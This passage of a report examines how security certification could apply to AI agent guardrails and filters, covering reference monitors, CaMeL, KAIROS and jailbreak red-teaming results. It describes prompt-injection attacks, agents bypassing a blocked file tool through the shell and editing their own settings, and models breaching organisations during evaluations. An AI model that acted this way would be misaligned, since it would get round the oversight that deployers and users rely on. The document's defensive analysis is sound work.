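The TPM-Fail flaw affected an STMicroelectronics computer security chip that held both a Common Criteria and a FIPS 140-2 certificate. The French scheme had certified the chip in 2018, and the flaw's public identifier dates from 2019. The chip's main purpose is to keep keys secret, so it would be hard to argue that this attack was outside the scope of the evaluation. The researchers who discovered the flaw named one affected certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues found six that covered vulnerable firmware versions.

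The blame is less clear for Minerva, which affected a smart card called Athena IDProtect. The card used a separately certified cryptographic library from Atmel, which offered a secure set of functions and a fast set. Only the secure set protected against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption. The researchers who found the flaw think the card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake. If so, the library worked as its security target described, and the card's evaluators missed the developers' mistake. Janovsky and colleagues found 32 other certificates that referred to the vulnerable library and might be affected.

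In a third attack, researchers extracted a cryptographic key from the chip in Google's Titan security key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Developing the attack on that chip would have been difficult, so they first developed it on a smart card with a similar chip that they could control more easily. They found such cards through public certification reports. The public reports that help people trace a flaw could therefore also help an attacker.

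### A PIN terminal and a paperclip

Shops use PIN-entry devices to read a customer's bank card and PIN. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson demonstrated cheap attacks on two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They tapped the poorly protected connection between the card and the device. In one attack, as Patel describes it, they hooked a paperclip onto an internal line through a small hole in the case.

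A laboratory had evaluated the Ingenico device against a Common Criteria protection profile from APACS, the British banks' trade association. The main purpose of such a device is to protect card details and PINs, and even a modest evaluation should find an attack this cheap.

Sources disagree on whether this counts as a failed certificate. Drimer and colleagues call both devices certified, and Patel does too when describing the paperclip attack. But according to the researchers' slides, also titled *Thinking inside the box*, the British authority responsible for the Common Criteria replied that the Ingenico device was only "evaluated". No certification body had reviewed the laboratory's work and issued a certificate, so the evaluation report was not public.

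The authority had a point, since review by a certification body is one of the main safeguards in the Common Criteria. But the device was in wide use because of the evaluation, and a shopper could hardly have known that the evaluation hadn't been reviewed. This case doesn't show whether a review would have caught the flaw.

### Nine ways an evaluation can fail

Patel sorts evaluation problems into nine classes, in chronological order from the first draft of the security target to the years after certification. The last column of the table is inferred from Patel's account of each problem's consequences.

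| Class | What goes wrong | Who mainly suffers |
|---|---|---|
| E1: Scope | The boundary includes parts that the vendor cannot document, or leaves out parts that customers rely on | Vendor or buyer |
| E2: Profile conformance | The product lacks something the profile requires, such as local storage for audit records | Vendor |
| E3: Requirement coverage | The product does not behave as its security target claims | Vendor, if the laboratory notices |
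| E4: Evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict | Vendor and laboratory |
| E5: Cryptography | The vendor makes exact claims about chips and libraries that other companies built | Vendor |
| E6: Functional testing | Evaluators test some functions less thoroughly because they are hard to reach | Buyer |
| E7: Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | Buyer |
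| E8: Guidance | The manual does not lead to the evaluated configuration | Buyer |
| E9: Later changes | The product or its settings change after certification | Buyer |

Problems that mainly hurt the vendor tend to cause delays. In E3, for example, a security target might list twelve cipher suites (combinations of algorithms for encrypted connections) when the device supports only nine. This is usually an honest mistake. Vendors copy claims from an older product's security target, or write them from a specification sheet, instead of checking the version they send to the laboratory. Evaluators can find the error by trying each cipher suite, and the vendor then has to correct its claims.

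In E5, a vendor may have to prove that a device destroys old encryption keys. Flash memory spreads writes over many cells to reduce wear, so a command to erase a key can succeed while a copy survives elsewhere on the chip. The vendor then has to prove that no copy remains, using hardware that was never designed to allow such a proof.

Problems that reach the buyer are harder to notice. In E6, evaluators can easily test how a device responds to incoming connections because they control the other end. Connections that the device starts itself are harder to test, and evaluators sometimes have to copy their tools onto the device. In E8, a device may lose a required setting when it restarts. The instructions for the evaluated configuration are also often in a separate supplement, and some administrators run a certified product for years without knowing the supplement exists.

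The classification is useful as a list of things to check, but one evaluator's experience at one laboratory cannot show which problems are most common. Patel had the least personal experience with vulnerability analysis, the activity that matters most for Minerva and TPM-Fail. Confidentiality rules also prevented Patel from describing clients' cases, so the examples come from public documents.

Patel concludes that vendors could prevent seven of the nine classes of problem through their own decisions. The other two, E7 and E9, result from the way the Common Criteria works. This conclusion is probably right about many delays, but it follows partly from the method, because one condition for including a problem was that a vendor could have prevented it.

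### The vendor pays the laboratory

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) argues that there is a deeper cause: the vendor both chooses the laboratory and pays it. A strict laboratory takes more of the vendor's time and money, but the vendor can get the same certificate through a lenient one. Buyers cannot easily tell how strict an evaluation was, so they will not pay more for a product that had a strict one. Over time, strict laboratories could lose business to lenient ones.

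People harmed by a bad evaluation may have no influence over it. According to *Thinking inside the box*, British banks treated customers as negligent if a fraudulent payment had been authorised with their PIN. Cardholders could therefore bear the loss when a terminal leaked their PIN, even though they had chosen neither the terminal nor the laboratory. The slides recommend making banks liable because banks can improve security.

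The schemes' operators reply that laboratories are supervised. An independent body has to accredit them, and a government body grants the certificate. The scheme's validators also monitor the work, as NIAP's did for Windows 2000 and the Palo Alto Networks firewall. This supervision makes it harder for a laboratory to skip required work, but it is less likely to reveal that evaluators never thought of an attack, because the documents would not mention it.

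Another reply is that evaluators find flaws that vendors then fix before certification. Patel's account of false claims supports this, and some published security targets show that vendors changed their claims during the evaluation. The corpus study does not measure this benefit, because flaws fixed during evaluation do not normally appear in a public database.

But outsiders cannot check how large the benefit is. In a blog post titled *Common Criteria*, Adam Shostack, a security specialist, argues that vendors can keep trying in private, so no product fails an evaluation. If schemes published the number and severity of the flaws evaluators found, buyers could judge the benefit on evidence.

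Being paid might make a laboratory lenient, but the known cases do not establish that payment caused the failures. Skilled evaluators with no financial pressure could also have missed a new timing attack. One test would be to compare laboratories by the number of vulnerabilities later found in the products they evaluated. Janovsky and colleagues already extract the laboratories' names from the certification documents, but a fair comparison would have to account for differences in the products each laboratory examines.

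Some critics accept that evaluations do some good. Shapiro told GCN (2007), an American trade publication, that the scheme was sound and no worse than other inspections, but not cost-effective. This seems to fairly summarize the public evidence on benefits, though there is less evidence on costs. An evaluation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and nobody has measured how many attacks it prevents.

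### What a partial certificate establishes

| Subject | What the certificate establishes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Certified function | The function passed the laboratory's checks against its stated requirements | The function has no flaws |
| Requirements | Evaluators accepted the argument that the requirements and assumptions counter the listed threats | The list includes the threats that the buyer faces |
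| Environment | The vendor relied on certain stated conditions | The buyer's network, staff and building meet those conditions |
| Attackers | Evaluators found no working attack within the assumed attacker's ability | The function resists stronger attackers or newer techniques |
| Rest of the product | The certified functions lie within a stated boundary | Functions outside the boundary work, or cannot endanger those inside |
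| Version and settings | The laboratory examined one particular configuration | The buyer is running that configuration |
| Assurance level | Evaluators did a defined amount of checking | The function will fail less often than one with a lower level |
| Oversight | A scheme reviewed the laboratory's work | The scheme repeated the tests |

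## What would a security target for an AI agent's guardrail say?

A vendor can fairly easily write a testable requirement for a guardrail that checks e-mail addresses, but can hardly write one for a guardrail that blocks harmful text. Many AI agents rely on both kinds.

### How exactly can people specify each guardrail?

The main guardrails, roughly from the easiest to specify to the hardest, are:

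- Policy gates on tool calls. A tool call is the model's request to run a program, such as one that sends an e-mail. Because the gate's rules are explicit, a tester can work out the right answer for any input.
- Sandboxes and network limits, which confine the agent to certain files and internet addresses. Their rules are as exact as a firewall's but coarse. A sandbox that lets the agent reach the mail server treats all messages alike.
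- Information-flow rules, which depend on where data came from and who may read it, as in "Text from the payroll folder may go only to the payroll team." People can state such rules exactly, but the system has to track data through every step to apply them.
- Human approval steps. A vendor can specify exactly which actions must wait for a person, but not that the person will decide well.
- Learned filters on text. Developers describe the job in words such as "block malicious instructions", and a trained model decides what that covers.

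Policy gates can enforce rules that cover several actions together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that works out what state a tool call would lead to and blocks the call if that state breaks a rule. With a rule about daily totals, such a gate could stop an agent that splits one large payment into twenty small ones.

### The reference monitor

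An exact rule is of little use if the agent can avoid or alter the mechanism that enforces it. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson set out three conditions for trusting such a mechanism, which security engineers call a reference monitor. Every access must go through it, nobody outside it may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify.

The Common Criteria has a close counterpart, an assurance requirement called ADV_ARC. The vendor has to explain how the security functions protect themselves, how they stay separate from untrusted programs, and why nothing can bypass them. JIL's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC)*, a European guidance document, says that evaluators would have to examine the entire product if its architecture were unsound. Certifying only part of a product therefore depends on this requirement. It applies only at EAL2 and above,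 so a vendor could get a guardrail certified at EAL1 without explaining why the agent cannot bypass it.

The table applies Anderson's conditions to each kind of guardrail. Its entries are judgements about typical designs, and individual products may do better or worse.

| Guardrail | Always invoked? | Safe from tampering? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | Only if the agent has no other route to the same resource | Yes, if it runs outside the agent's reach | Usually |
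| Sandbox or network limit | Yes, for everything that crosses its edge | Yes, if the host computer is sound | Sometimes, since isolation software can be large |
| Information-flow rules | Only where the tracking reaches | Yes, if the tracking runs outside the model | With difficulty, since every operation on data needs a correct rule |
| Human approval | Only if every relevant action waits for it | Only if the agent cannot distort what the person sees | The waiting mechanism is, but the person's judgement is not |
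| Learned filter | Only if all the relevant text passes through it | The program can be, but attackers write some of its input | No |

The table leaves out rules in the model's prompt because they are not outside the model. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ring-0 by Default* that such rules meet none of the three conditions.

Li and colleagues also tested three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that their checks were often built into individual tools. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the permitted folder even in the agent's most permissive mode. But the agent could also run arbitrary shell commands, which could write to the same place. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. A certificate for the file tool's check would have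 been accurate but almost useless, because the check didn't stop the agent from writing outside the folder.

Tampering was possible too. In the most permissive mode, all three agents could edit their own settings files, although the researchers did not test whether the agents then adopted the changes. Codex CLI, which can use a second model to review actions, stored that model's verdict in a file the agent could write to. The reviewing model also read the agent's justification for each action, which could influence its verdict. A person who approves actions based on the agent's description could be influenced in the same way.

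Li and colleagues tested the reviewing models in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failure, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, and the agent's action stayed blocked in all ten cases. A laboratory could certify this blocking behaviour even for a learned filter whose judgement it could not certify.

### A draft for an e-mail agent

The following security target is an example written for this report, which no vendor has claimed and no laboratory has evaluated. It concerns an agent that reads a company's inbox, drafts replies and sends them. The agent's gate must block messages to anyone not on a list of approved recipients.

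The target of evaluation is the gate alone. It includes the program that checks outgoing messages, the list, the log and the administrator's interface. The gate runs as a separate service and holds the only password for sending mail. The model, the agent's other tools, the operating system and the mail server belong to the operational environment. The vendor could therefore replace the model without changing the gate.

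The draft lists four threats:

- T.REDIRECT: An attacker sends the agent a message containing instructions, and the agent tries to send company data to the attacker.
- T.DISGUISE: The agent submits a message whose recipients the gate reads differently from the mail server.
- T.TAMPER: The agent changes the list, the log or the gate itself.
- T.FAILURE: The gate crashes or runs out of memory, and a message leaves unchecked.

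The agent counts as hostile in these threats. Its developers presumably mean well, but the model may follow instructions that an attacker planted in its inbox, and the gate cannot detect when this has happened.

The draft also makes four assumptions:

- A.ONLY_ROUTE: The company's mail server accepts the agent's messages only from the gate, and the agent cannot reach any other mail service.
- A.PLATFORM: The operating system keeps the agent out of the gate's memory and files.
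- A.DELIVERY: The mail server delivers each message only to the addresses that the gate passed on.
- A.ADMIN: Administrators are competent and honest, and keep the list correct.

A.ONLY_ROUTE matters most, and the customer has to make it true. One way to do this for cloud systems, proposed in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), is to make them reject every password or key except the gate's. This helps only with systems the customer controls, so the customer would also need a network limit to keep the agent away from outside mail services. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes a conformance profile for high-risk AI actions, also relies on whoever deploys the system to rule out other routes. Even a leading AI company can get its environment wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

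### Requirements and tests for the gate

The draft can take all its functional requirements from the catalogue in Common Criteria (2022), so it needs no extended components. The table paraphrases these requirements with their blanks filled in.

| Component | Requirement |
|---|---|
| FDP_IFC.2, complete information flow control | The gate shall apply the recipient rule to every message that the agent submits. |
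| FDP_IFF.1, simple security attributes | The gate shall pass on a message only if every delivery address is on the list. It shall refuse the whole message if any address is not on the list or is ambiguous. |
| FDP_ACC.1 and FDP_ACF.1, access control | The agent may submit messages and read refusals. It may not read the mail password or change the list, the rules or the log. |
| FMT_MSA.1, FMT_MSA.3 and FMT_SMR.1, management | The list shall start empty. Only an administrator may change it, and the agent's account may never hold that role. |
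| FAU_GEN.1, audit | The gate shall record the time, delivery addresses and decision for every message, and every change to the list. |
| FPT_FLS.1, self-protection | If the gate fails or cannot read its list, no message shall leave. |

The words "delivery address" matter because an e-mail carries its recipients in two places. The "To" and "Cc" lines are part of the message, but the mail server delivers to a separate set of addresses, called the envelope. Blind-copied recipients normally appear only in the envelope. A gate that checked only the visible lines could approve a message to the company's lawyer that the server also delivered to an attacker.

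"Complete" in the name of FDP_IFC.2 means that the rule must cover every flow of information within the target of evaluation. The requirement does not apply to routes that never enter the gate.

EAL4 would be a reasonable assurance level, because evaluators would want to see the source code for the part of the gate that interprets addresses. The choice of level also depends on the assumed attacker. Anyone can e-mail the agent from an ordinary computer, so an attack scores no points for access or equipment. If an expert with only public knowledge needed a month to defeat the gate, the attack would score 10 points, and the gate could still pass at EAL2 or EAL3 but would fail at EAL4.

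The tests should not depend on what a model does. In some of their experiments, Li and colleagues replaced the model with a script that issued the agent's own tool calls, which shows whether a check holds regardless of what the model attempts. Runs with a real model are weaker evidence. If a check holds in five runs out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still goes down to 57%. Li and colleagues also counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it, and they judged the outcome from the state of the machine rather than the agent's account.

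With a script in place of the model, an evaluator could:

1. send a message to an approved address, then change only the delivery address and check that the mail server receives nothing;
2. combine approved and unapproved recipients in one message, including in blind copies;
3. submit malformed and unusual addresses, and compare how the gate and the mail server read each one;
4. use the agent's account to try to change the list, read the mail password and edit the log;
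5. stop the gate, fill its disk and corrupt its list while messages are waiting; and
6. compare the gate's log with the mail server's.

The search for vulnerabilities would probably focus mostly on e-mail addresses that the gate and the mail server interpret differently. The address format allows comments, quotation marks and several alphabets, so two programs can easily parse an unusual address in different ways.

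### What the certificate would leave open

Even if the gate passes every test, an attacker could still trick the agent into writing to an approved recipient. The company's accountant is on the list, so the gate would allow a message asking the accountant to change a supplier's bank details. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who should not have that authority.

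The agent may also have a tool that bypasses the gate. With access to a calendar, it could invite an outsider to a meeting and paste confidential text into the description. The calendar service would send the invitation from its own server, so the text would get out even if every assumption in the security target were true. The vendor could put the calendar tool behind the gate, but would then have to do the same for shared documents, web forms and any tool that a customer adds later.

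Finally, the policy may be wrong. An administrator who is tired of adding addresses one by one might ask for a version of the gate that accepts whole domains, and then approve the domain of a public webmail provider. Anyone can open an account there, including the attacker, so the gate could enforce the policy correctly and still accept the attacker's address.

Having a model write the rules doesn't solve the problem. Progent is a policy gate whose rules a language model derives from each task. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office tasks and 629 attacks that plant instructions in what the agent reads. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 11.5% of the attacks succeeded with Progent and 47.0% without a defence. Progent enforces its rules mechanically, so the rules presumably allowed most of the attacks that succeeded.

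### CaMeL and the price of a guarantee

Some researchers have tried to guarantee more than a list of recipients can. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a summary of some meeting notes to Julie:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
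2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs the summary, it calls a quarantined model, which can read the notes but cannot use any tools.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy.

If the notes contain the sentence "Also send this to Mallory", the agent does not follow it, because the model that wrote the program never received it. Untrusted data cannot add actions to the plan, a property called control-flow integrity. This property does not protect the values that the plan uses. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to the address given in the notes, an attacker could change the address without changing the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL's labels and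 policies are meant to stop.

The plan and the policies reduce performance by very different amounts. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies off and then on. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, ran CaMeL on the whole benchmark. The table compares these results with those of Hempel and colleagues. RANDORI is the design that Garby and colleagues propose, and KAIROS is the one that Hempel and colleagues propose.

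| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues, all tasks, GPT-4.1 | None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| | CaMeL with policies | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| | KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL without policies | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| | CaMeL with policies | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
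| | RANDORI | 2 of 432 | 75.0% |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. These reruns suggest that description is too generous once the policies are on. The attack rates also need careful reading, because AgentDojo's planted instructions are fixed and a "success" is sometimes harmless. In the only attack that got past the defence in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel, which the benchmark counts as a success.

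CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less when the model is stronger. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models on a benchmark of industrial tasks. It lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, they ran CaMeL without policies, and although better models write better plans, they can't complete a task that requires a forbidden action. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and the policy forbids payments based on untrusted files, no model can complete the task. In the banking tests, CaMeL with policies completed 37.5% of tasks with each of the two models that Garby and colleagues tried.

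Planning everything in advance is even harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write long programs with branches for whatever might appear. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the agent solved 31 (28%) of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the isolation.

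Foerster and colleagues also left out security policies, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. They showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to a malicious website. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the attack did not violate control-flow integrity.

### From a design argument to a proof

The CaMeL paper does not prove that the system's tracking is sound, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in it. In one example, a program sets a flag to "rich" and clears it only if the customer's account balance is below a threshold. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the balance is high, nothing changes the flag, so CaMeL treats it as public and allows an e-mail that reveals the customer's wealth.

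Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved its security guarantee in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Roughly, untrusted data cannot influence trusted values, and secrets cannot influence public ones, except through whether the program finishes. The proof covers the actual software that runs the agent, so no separate implementation could contain a mistake the proof missed.

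As its one deliberate exception, the language lets a plan "endorse" a piece of untrusted data, which means treating it as trusted from then on. RANDORI, an agent built in this language, withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to make a payment by following a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement the attack fails, but so do some legitimate tasks. With one model, the agent completed 30 of 48 tasks without endorsement and 36 with it.

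In an evaluation at EAL6 or EAL7, such a proof would be excellent evidence of correct implementation. But the theorem does not establish that the labels are correct. If a developer labels an attacker-controlled inbox as trusted, or forgets to put a check on a sensitive tool, the agent is unsafe even though the proof is still valid.

A guarantee for one agent may also not hold for a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent notifications. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The coordinator included the instruction in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

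This is the mismatch between assumptions and guarantees that can undermine any system of certified parts. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, every hierarchy of such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. They fix it by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and having the interpreter enforce the separation. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels. The much simpler gate in the draft security target would also have stopped the e-mail about the applicants if the outside address was not on its list.

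KAIROS divides the work in a way that would suit a partial certificate well. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it. A script that the agent wrote gets the same check as an official tool, which avoids the problem with Gemini CLI's shell. Fixed rules release some actions and can refuse others. KAIROS holds most of the rest while the agent keeps working, and a language model or a person later decides whether to release them.

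Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing takes effect outside the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is fully hostile. This assumes that the host computer and the monitor work correctly and that there are no other channels out of the virtual machine. The guarantee does not cover whether the monitor releases the right things. When the monitor refused everything the fixed rules could not approve, the agent completed 42.7% of its tasks instead of 85.1%, with no measurable change in successful attacks. About half of the useful work therefore depended on a language model's judgement. Against an attacker who kept rewriting the planted instructions, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence.

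A vendor could reasonably seek a certificate for the confinement and the fixed rules, and leave the language model outside the scope of the evaluation. The benchmark results would help little with this. AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so Hempel and colleagues had to connect KAIROS to it through an adapter, and no attack in these tests reached the virtual machine's real boundary. A laboratory would have to test the confinement at that boundary.

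## Can a filter that is itself a trained model be certified?

Evaluators could certify that the program around a learned filter works, how often the filter made mistakes on a defined set of messages, and how much effort testers needed to defeat it. They could not certify that it "blocks harmful requests", because nobody has specified exactly which requests are harmful. An agent's vendor can sometimes avoid this problem by certifying only the agent's confinement and the fixed rules. But when the text itself is dangerous, such as a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon, the filter may be the main protection.

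### Correctness without an exact specification

*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets its intended use. A laboratory can verify a payment gate, and a single 600-euro payment that goes through without approval proves the gate is faulty.

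A single miss proves much less about a learned filter. If the filter lets through a question about pesticides that could help a poisoner, people may disagree about whether the question was harmful. Even if they agree that it was, the filter may be working as designed, because its developers never expected it to be right every time. Whether the filter is correctly implemented and whether it performs well enough therefore become the same question of how often it is wrong and on which inputs.

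Anthropic's filters come fairly close to having a written specification. For the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developers wrote a "constitution" that defines categories of harmful and permitted content, then used it to generate training examples. A laboratory could review the constitution much as it reviews the requirements in a security target. But the filter learns from the examples, and nobody can check line by line that it learned the categories as the constitution defines them.

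The tests have a similar problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had language models write marking criteria for each dangerous question and grade the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. Other testers could repeat this procedure, but the verdict treated as correct comes from another trained model, which makes its own mistakes.

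A security target for a learned filter would therefore need to keep these claims apart:

- **The surrounding program works.** A learned filter usually gives each message a score, and ordinary code blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Evaluators can check that every message reaches the filter, that the code applies the threshold, and that nothing gets through if the filter crashes.
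- **The error rate is below a stated limit.** Evaluators can estimate this from a sample of messages, at a particular threshold.
- **The filter resists a stated attacker.** Evaluators have to try to defeat it, and can score the effort they needed for attack potential.

### How many trials does an error rate need?

Suppose a filter misses a share *p* of harmful requests. A laboratory picks *n* harmful requests independently and at random, and the filter catches them all. The probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

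(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the filter misses one request instead of none, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

| Miss rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | About 300 | About 470 |
| 0.1% or more | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
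| 0.01% or more | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

Claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials. This is affordable if a computer can grade the results, but expensive if experts have to write and judge every request.

The laboratory also has to fix the number of trials in advance and report every attempt at the test. A filter that misses 1% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-trial test without a miss. If the vendor can take the test ten times, with fresh requests each time, the filter has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Buyers would not learn of the failed attempts, because Common Criteria schemes publish only successful evaluations.

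### When the bound stops being true

The calculation requires independent trials. If a tester writes ten harmful requests and rewords each one thirty times, the filter may treat all thirty versions alike. The 300 trials then provide little more information than ten, and ten trials without a miss leave open a miss rate of up to 26%.

The sample also has to resemble the inputs the filter will receive in use. Nobody has a complete list of harmful requests to sample from, so testers write their own or collect them from past attacks. The miss rate may change when the service gains users who write in another language, or when the developers replace the model whose answers the filter checks.

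The calculation is least useful against an attacker. Suppose a filter catches every harmful request except those in one unusual style, which make up 0.5% of the harmful requests it receives. There is a 22% chance that 300 random trials will include none of these. The laboratory would then correctly report a miss rate below 1%, but an attacker who discovered the style could still get through every time.

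A bound of 1% would not make a filter suitable for a SIL 2 function, although the numbers look alike, because the SIL bands assume that failures happen by chance. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that attackers typically find ways around defences that once worked. Testers who adapt their attacks in the same way have found many defences weaker than first reported.

### False alarms

A filter that blocks every message has a miss rate of zero. A certified miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

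*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four commercial guardrails for AI agents. It reports that DKnownAI Guard had the best scores, catching 96.5% of threats and correctly passing 90.4% of harmless inputs. It therefore wrongly flagged almost one harmless input in ten, although these inputs may have been harder to classify than ordinary messages. The company that makes DKnownAI Guard ran the comparison, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

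Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a filter refuses can be harmless even if its false alarm rate is very low. If a service receives a million requests a day, ten of them harmful, and its filter refuses 0.05% of all requests, it refuses 500 a day. At least 490 of those (98%) are harmless.

Averages also don't show which users are wrongly flagged. The main filter component that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other filters did, so a biologist might be flagged regularly while most users never notice the filter.

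False alarms are easier to measure than misses because ordinary traffic is plentiful and most people who send harmless messages aren't trying to mislead the filter. A laboratory could probably certify a false-alarm rate for a particular group of users with some confidence.

### Measurements of a deployed filter

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic designed their system to stop a chatbot from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the chatbot's model computes internally as it writes. The probe monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the second filter to decide whether to stop the answer.

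This design makes it harder to define the boundary of an evaluation because the probe, unlike a policy gate, depends on the internal workings of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A certificate for the filter would have to name that model and would probably lapse when Anthropic replaced it.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a filter normally records its decisions without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, whereas the first version of Constitutional Classifiers had refused 0.38%.

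To measure resistance, they paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that defeat the safeguards on most questions in a field. The red-teamers, as such testers are known, worked on eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five. They compared the production system with three earlier designs:

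| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two such filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

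Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. The one successful attack took 30 hours to find, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

These results are impressive, but the rate of 0.005 per thousand does not mean that the filter misses one harmful request in 200,000. A red-teamer may make thousands of failed attempts while developing one method, then use that method repeatedly. The 30 hours are probably more informative, since they indicate how much effort a skilled person needed.

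The number of vulnerabilities is also small. If the previous generation and the production system were equally strong, and every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a difference at least this favourable to the production system would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater because attempts by the same person are not independent. The production system may well be stronger, but a certification body should not accept that from these counts alone.

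A filter's apparent strength also depends on who attacks it. In the paid programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that got the system with two filters in sequence to answer all the questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools. An evaluator could therefore pass or fail the same filter, depending on which attacker they assume.

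The researchers also tested components on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Their best probe, working alone, let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The 1.4% figure is closer to a conventional error rate, and another laboratory with the same data could reproduce it. But it may be too low, because recorded attackers cannot adapt to a new filter.

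An independent laboratory should also insist that the vendor fix every setting before seeing the test data. When the researchers combined pairs of filters, they chose the weighting that worked best on the test set itself. That choice probably made little difference here, because weighting the probe and the small filter equally did almost as well.

### Certified robustness

Machine-learning researchers also use "certified" to mean mathematically proved. A filter has certified robustness if someone has proved that no change of a specified kind to its input can alter its decision. For image classifiers, the proof usually covers small changes to the pixels. For text, it may cover a limited number of added or replaced words.

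One method for text, known as erase-and-check, deals with attackers who add a string of characters to the end of a harmful request to confuse the filter. Say the method should withstand up to 20 added tokens (words or pieces of words):

1. The filter checks the message as it arrived.
2. It removes the last token and checks again, then removes the last two, and so on up to 20.
3. It blocks the message if any of the 21 versions looks harmful.

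The proof is short. If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens to the end, one of the 21 versions is the original harmful request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, it will block the message whatever the attacker added.

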